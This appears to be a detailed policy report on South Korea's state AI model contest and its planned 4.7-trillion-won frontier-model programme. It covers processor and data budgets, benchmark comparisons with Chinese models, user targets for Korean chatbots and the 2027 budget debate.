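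The science ministry has set a target of 20 trillion won, about $13.5 billion, in public and private investment in manufacturing AI by 2030, according to EconoTimes. It hopes the investment will generate more than 100 trillion won in economic value, a fivefold return. The investment target is nearly 40 times the contest's public budget, but much of the money would have to come from companies, which might have invested some of it anyway.

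Korean manufacturers already have many factory robots to which they could add AI, but they may not need the contest's models to do so. A robot arm has to recognise objects and control its movements, and a factory inspection system has to spot faults in pictures. The contest mostly produced large language models, which are better suited to reading manuals, writing software and planning work.

Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) reports in *After Dokpamo* that former contest participants are expanding in defence, shipbuilding and robotics, and focuses on Naver, NC AI and Motif, all of which the ministry had eliminated. Their activity eases the worry that losing teams would give up and leave South Korea with only two serious developers, though it does not show that any shipyard has become more productive.

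The security project offers the best examples of named industrial users. Its members include the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, and KEPCO KDN, which provides computer services to the electricity industry. The group plans trials in seven sectors, including power, finance, semiconductors and defence. The companies would use the models to protect their networks, but they can't start testing until a model is available.

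When SK Telecom reached the contest's third round in August, it said it had succeeded in spreading its models through industry and daily life. The figures Ahn and Seo reported for its new model were test results, including an average gain of 32.2 percentage points over its predecessor on 14 benchmarks. They did not measure the hours saved or defects prevented, which a customer would want to know.

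### How many people use Korean models

The user numbers for AI for All are still targets, because only invited testers could use it before the launch. Each operator wants about 5 million monthly users by the end of December, and SK Telecom hopes for about 10 million in 2027. A launch on 15 December gives them 17 days to meet the first target.

That is more plausible for Kakao than it sounds, because about one in ten KakaoTalk users would have to try the service once. According to Seo, KT's partners together have more than 60 million points of contact with users. That is more than the country's population, so the total must count many people more than once. Audiences this large make it easy to offer people an AI service, but they are not evidence that people want to use it regularly.

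Commonly cited figures on AI use do not show how Korean chatbots compare with foreign ones. Downloads of open-weight models such as LG's EXAONE 4.0 can come from anywhere in the world, and one download may serve thousands of people or nobody. Microsoft's estimate of the share of South Koreans who use AI counts users of Korean and foreign services together. A proper comparison would count regular users and paying customers of each in the same way.

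The operators seem to expect tough competition. Kim Se-woong, a vice president at Kakao, told reporters in September that Korean services might struggle for now to beat American tools on performance alone, and that Kakao would compete on convenience. Lee Jin-hyung of KT thought that general search and conversation would not be enough to attract users. The admission is more credible than their user targets because executives launching a product seldom volunteer that foreign competitors are better.

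The first useful figures may come in March 2027, when the ministry expects to compare the three services. Kim Kyung-man said the ministry would probably give more of the processor budget to services with more users and heavier use. This would send processors where people need them, but it would also reward an operator for opening its AI automatically whenever someone searches or sends a message. The number of people who return by choice would be a better measure.

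The service is free, so even that number will not show whether it can support itself. Choi and Yoon report that the operators still need a business model to keep it free after state support ends.

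## The plan for a separate frontier model, August to December 2026

On 25 August, the day before Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third for the second time, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the Cabinet that the state contest could not continue in its existing form. According to Kim Hyun-ah's report, Bae explained that because processors were so scarce at the start, the ministry had made companies compete for them. He also compared Korean models, which had about 300 to 750 billion parameters, with leading foreign ones, which had several trillion. He said the government would supply more processors and data in 2027 for an attempt at a frontier model.

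### Why the ministry changed its approach

The ministry had begun to doubt the contest well before August. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters, according to Lee Na-yeon, that the ministry's review began in April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a forerunner of the model that the United States put under export control in June. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and they agreed that Mythos had greatly raised the standard of competition. It concluded that the contest was too small a response, but went ahead with the second cut two months later.

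A country can stay third while the first two pull further ahead, so the ranking did not remove this worry. In August, the best Korean model scored 47 and the best model in the world scored 63. Bae later wrote on Facebook that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could grow much wider, as Nam Hyun-woo reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

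His comparison of model sizes is his least convincing reason, since LG's contest model was the largest of the four in August and scored lowest. The shortage of processors is a better reason, because developers need processors to run experiments and train on more data, whatever the size of the model.

Bae also wanted a Korean frontier model for security reasons. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reported that he wanted to keep the country from becoming subordinate to others as the United States and China competed. In October he told the National Assembly that South Korea also needed such a model to defend against cyberattacks.

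Ryu said the ministry had asked the contest's companies whether giving each of them more processors would be enough to catch up. They answered that the country would have to pool its resources. The companies know better than most what training a large model takes, but they are also among the most likely to receive the pooled money.

### What 4.7 trillion won would buy

Ryu presented the new programme on 2 October. Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) put the state's contribution at 4.7 trillion won, or $3.48 billion. The government would buy shares with this money instead of giving it away, so that the public could receive part of any profits. One option is for several of the country's leading developers to take part in a special purpose company, set up for a single project. The companies would have to match the state's money with private investment.

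Most of the state's money would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin processors. Seo Hyo-bin's *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year* (2026) lists 3.85 trillion won (other reports round this to 3.9 trillion) for the processors and 800 billion won for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data.

| | State contest | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | about $350 million | about $3.5 billion |
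| Form of support | rented processors, data and grants | purchase of shares |
| Processors | about 1,000 B200s for each of three teams in the third round | 10,000 Vera Rubins |
| Data | about $45 million | about $590 million |
| Goal | 95% of the performance of recent leading models | close to the best Chinese open models |

The state would spend about ten times as much on this plan as on the contest, and the total would be about twenty times as much if private investors matched the state's spending. The budget is equivalent to 385 million won (about $285,000) per processor, more than twice the 163 million won per processor in the government's earlier purchase of 10,000. Newer processors cost more, and the budget probably also covers servers, networking and other equipment.

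The data would also be expensive, at 0.8 won per token. A trillion tokens is only part of what a frontier model needs, since Naver used 6 trillion in the first training stage of its 32-billion-parameter contest model. At that price, the ministry is probably planning to buy licensed or specially written material to supplement the ordinary text developers already have.

Private investors may be harder to find than processors. Matching the state's contribution would take another $3.5 billion, about twice what investors put into all Korean AI companies in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. The most likely source is groups such as SK, LG and Naver, which can invest their own profits. But Ryu has also promised start-ups a fair chance to take part. A company like Motif could bring skilled engineers but very little money.

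Yoo Seon-hee raised a related objection on 14 October in the column *4.7 Trillion Won for Frontier AI, but Still No Blueprint* (2026), arguing that companies could not yet tell what they would gain by joining. The ministry had not published the selection criteria or the form of support. Investors being asked for hundreds of billions of won would also want to know who would control the company and who would own the model. Ryu had not settled either question, or whether foreigners could invest.

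Electricity should be a smaller obstacle, if companies build the data centres now planned in South Korea, which are due to reach 8.4 gigawatts by 2029. If each new processor needs about 3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, all 10,000 would draw 30 megawatts, or about 0.4% of that capacity. Nearly all of the new capacity would be for other work, so a large increase in Korean data centres would not by itself mean a better Korean model.

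The ministry's own budget for data centres is also separate from the frontier programme. Seo reports a 2027 budget of 796 billion won, up from 298 billion in 2026, for three "mega-projects" in data centres, AI for robots and other machines, and AI chips. The data-centre part pays for developing Korean equipment and testing it for export.

### Aiming for the best Chinese open models

Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for equality with America's richest developers. He thought South Korea could come close to China's best open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and the same amount from investors, according to Ahn Se-jun's *Ryu Je-myung: Dokpamo Will Continue, with a New Push for Frontier AI* (2026). He said a model at that level could already solve a great many problems. He also wanted to replace the contest's 95% target, which he now called vague, with a specific goal that the public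 would accept as worth the money.

Judging by the August scores, this goal looks modest for so much money. Motif 3 was only six points behind the best Chinese open-weight models, which scored 53, and its computing cost an estimated $15 million. The state plans to spend about 190 times that on processors alone. The comparison somewhat favors Motif, because the $15 million covers one model, while the new processors could train several over a number of years. Still, it suggests that the choice of developers will matter at least as much as the size of the budget.

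The Chinese models have also improved since August. By the end of October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Opus 5, the best model in the world in August, scoring 55 on version 4.3 of the index to Opus 5's 51. A programme that starts in March 2027 will have to catch up with whatever Chinese developers release while it is running.

The Korean scores from August can be converted only roughly to version 5.0. Claude Opus 5 kept 81% of its score between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. Between versions 4.3 and 5.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept 84% of its score, while GPT-6 Astra's rose by 8%. Applying Claude's change and then Kimi's to Motif 3's score of 47 gives about 32, while applying Claude's and then GPT-6 Astra's gives about 41. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46 on version 5.0, so Motif 3 would be about 5 to 14 points behind it. By the same method, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 would have between 21 and 27.

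These estimates are based on three other companies' models. Motif 3 could do better than estimated because version 5.0 relies heavily on work with tools. Motif 3 could also do worse if critics were right that Motif prepared for public tests.

The value of reaching the goal also depends on whether Chinese developers keep publishing their best models. Bae fears they might stop, in which case the Korean model could be the best one available for closed networks. If they continue, the state will have spent 4.7 trillion won mainly on independence and experience. The programme is therefore a kind of insurance against Chinese developers closing their models, and the case for it depends more on how likely that is than on South Korea's place in a ranking.

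### The dispute over two programmes

In late September Korean media reported that the ministry was considering dropping the contest's last evaluation. The ministry said it had made no such decision, and Bae wrote on Facebook on 29 September that the contest would continue alongside the frontier programme. He argued that industry does not always need a huge model, and that a factory or hospital may do better with one that is cheaper, faster, more secure or more specialised.

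Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, was not persuaded by the explanation that foreign progress had made the contest insufficient. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the government designed the contest, and that "What was lacking was our strategy." He has a point, since the contest's target was designed to rise with foreign models. Ryu's defence is that the government had always spoken of a "moving target", but that AI then advanced faster than anyone had planned for. That may excuse the change of budget, but it is a weaker excuse for dividing scarce processors among several teams. The ministry could have seen that drawback in 2025, although Ryu said the shortage had left it little choice.

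At the briefing on 2 October, Ryu described the change as an "evolution" of the contest, but journalists kept asking whether that meant the contest was ending. That night the ministry confirmed in a further statement that it would choose two finalists in February 2027 and support them through the year as planned. According to Nam, each finalist can have 1,000 processors throughout 2027 and can either join the frontier programme or adapt its existing model for industry.

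Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubted that the second choice would be worth much. He predicted in Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that Korean companies and public bodies would switch to the frontier model once it existed. He saw little reason to continue the contest just to honour an existing policy, and thought concentrating resources on the frontier could work better.

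His prediction is plausible for difficult work, but Bae is right that a very large model is expensive to run and that many customers will not need its full ability. However, the frontier team could also make smaller, cheaper versions of its model, as many AI companies do, and those would compete directly with the contest's models. The two programmes are most likely to stay distinct if the finalists use 2027 to collect industrial data and win customers that the frontier team does not have.

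Ending the contest would save little money. At the ministry's rental price for B200s, 1,000 processors for each of two finalists would cost about 160 billion won for the year, or 3.4% of the state's share in the frontier programme. The shortage of engineers is a more serious problem. Few in South Korea have trained a large model, and they could not give their full attention to both programmes. If both finalists join the frontier programme, the contest may have very few engineers left to use its money and processors in its final year.

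Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, asked the government to say first what the frontier model should achieve and how long it should take. He pointed out that the contest had also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." He suggested that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for the same data. Avoiding double payment should be easy, because the state has already paid for the contest's data and could negotiate licences that cover both programmes.

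Choi's demand for a clear goal is harder to meet and probably more important. In October, Ryu could name a rough level of ability but no test, date or minimum score. Without these, the government will have trouble deciding when to stop paying, especially once it owns part of the company and would lose money by admitting failure.

### Ha Jung-woo and the case for one team

Ha Jung-woo supported pooling. On 31 August he gave his first press conference as standing vice chairman of the national AI strategy council. A week later, at an event for the council's first anniversary, he said that government and companies must act as "one team". He argued that no country except the United States and China could compete in AI by leaving it to private companies, and that the task was too large for either companies or the government alone. Financial News' *Government and Companies Must Become One Team to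 Become Top 3* (2026) reported that he called securing processors the council's greatest achievement so far, because start-ups had found them scarce and expensive.

Other countries' experience gives him some support. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere rely largely on private investors, and in August neither had a model that scored as high as the two best Korean ones. Motif's rise after it joined the contest is also a good argument for public processors, but a less convincing one for a single team.

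If the ministry had pooled its resources in January 2026, after the first evaluation, LG would probably have led the project, since it had come first by a wide margin. Motif, which the ministry had already rejected once, would have had a minor part at best. Yet by August Motif had a better model than LG. The ministry found Motif through the contest because it had kept several teams going and let a new one in. A single team could have trained a larger model than any of the four, but if it had chosen the wrong approach, there would have been no Korean rival whose results could reveal the mistake.

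Artificial Analysis had praised the contest's competitive incentives in the same week that Bae questioned them. Both views can be defended, because competition shows who is good at training models, and the cost of the largest models then makes it attractive to bring the best people together. Pooling makes more sense now than it would have in 2025 because the ministry has learned more about Korean developers over two rounds. The ministry will lose much of the benefit of that knowledge if it gives the money to the companies with the most capital and treats the others as subcontractors.

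Ha also said the market should be able to run on its own once government support falls. The plan to buy shares fits that aim better than further grants would, because a company with investors has to find customers. But the plan also gives the state a financial interest in one developer's success while the state regulates AI and buys it for public services. Other Korean developers, including any contest finalist that stays out, would have reason to worry about unfair treatment.

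### The third evaluation

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage began the contest's third round in September and have until the end of January 2027. The ministry expects to finish the last evaluation in mid-February. It is still discussing the criteria with the teams, and after the dispute over Motif it plans to have each team sign a statement that it has understood the rules. This would prevent another argument over whether a team knew the rules, but would not address the complaint that the experts gave no reasons for their marks.

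Ryu wants to open the call for the frontier programme as soon as the budget is final and choose the companies in February at the earliest, using the results of the third evaluation. The programme should start in March. The two finalists will not join automatically, and companies from outside the contest can apply, which seems to leave room for Naver and Motif. The ministry is considering giving the finalists some priority, but Ryu said that this must not distort how it distributes the money.

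This order is awkward for the three teams because they will have to find partners and investors for a bid in the same weeks that they finish the models that will determine whether they stay in the contest. An outside company would only have to prepare a bid. An unnamed industry expert who had judged the contest complained in Lee Na-yeon's *Bids for the 4.7 Trillion Won Frontier AI Project to Open in December* (2026) that the ministry was starting a new project before it had finished evaluating the old one.

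February also looks early for the ministry, which is buying shares and so must wait for the state-owned Korea Development Bank to review the investment. Ryu expected the review to take considerable time. Two months is short for companies to form a group, raise trillions of won and pass the review, so a delay beyond March would not be surprising.

### The budget vote

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to Park Yun-ho's *Record 825 Trillion Won Budget Passes the National Assembly* (2026). Total spending will rise 13.3% from the original 2026 budget, helped by tax revenue from a semiconductor boom, so South Korea's chip industry is helping to pay for its attempt to catch up in AI models.

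The money for the frontier model comes from the new Future Response Fund, the most disputed part of the budget. The government designed the 162 trillion won fund to even out swings in tax revenue and to invest in strategic industries over the long term. The opposition People Power Party objected that the fund would let ministers spend too freely, and wanted to pay off national debt first. The two main parties reached a deal on the last day. Cho Jung-hoon reported that the government can now change 20% of the fund's spending plans without a vote, down from the 30% it had wanted, and can use spare money to repay debt.

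The settlement cut the fund's planned 2027 spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won, but probably did not affect the frontier programme. Edaily's *Future Response Fund Spending Falls by 6.4 Trillion Won* (2026) attributes much of the reduction to moving 11 projects, such as child allowances and marriage grants, to other parts of the budget. After the vote, Kim Dong-won's *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI* (2026) gave the AI budget as 9.4 trillion won, unchanged from September. The frontier programme makes up half of that sum, so a large cut to it would have shown in the total.

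Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that committee work on the fund had in effect stopped and that the main parties' negotiators had settled the remaining items in meetings without minutes, as Cho reported in *825 Trillion Won Budget Meets the Deadline for a Second Year* (2026). Such secrecy is common in budget talks, but it is more worrying here because the ministry had not yet decided who would run the frontier programme, who would own the model or how to measure success, and the vote was the Assembly's best chance to insist on answers before granting the money.

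After the money was approved, companies and academics told Kim Dong-won that the government should become an early customer for Korean AI if it wanted its spending to help Korean companies grow. A promise to buy would make it easier to attract the private half of the investment. But ministries and schools required to use the model could be stuck with a worse one unless the government kept the right to choose a better alternative.
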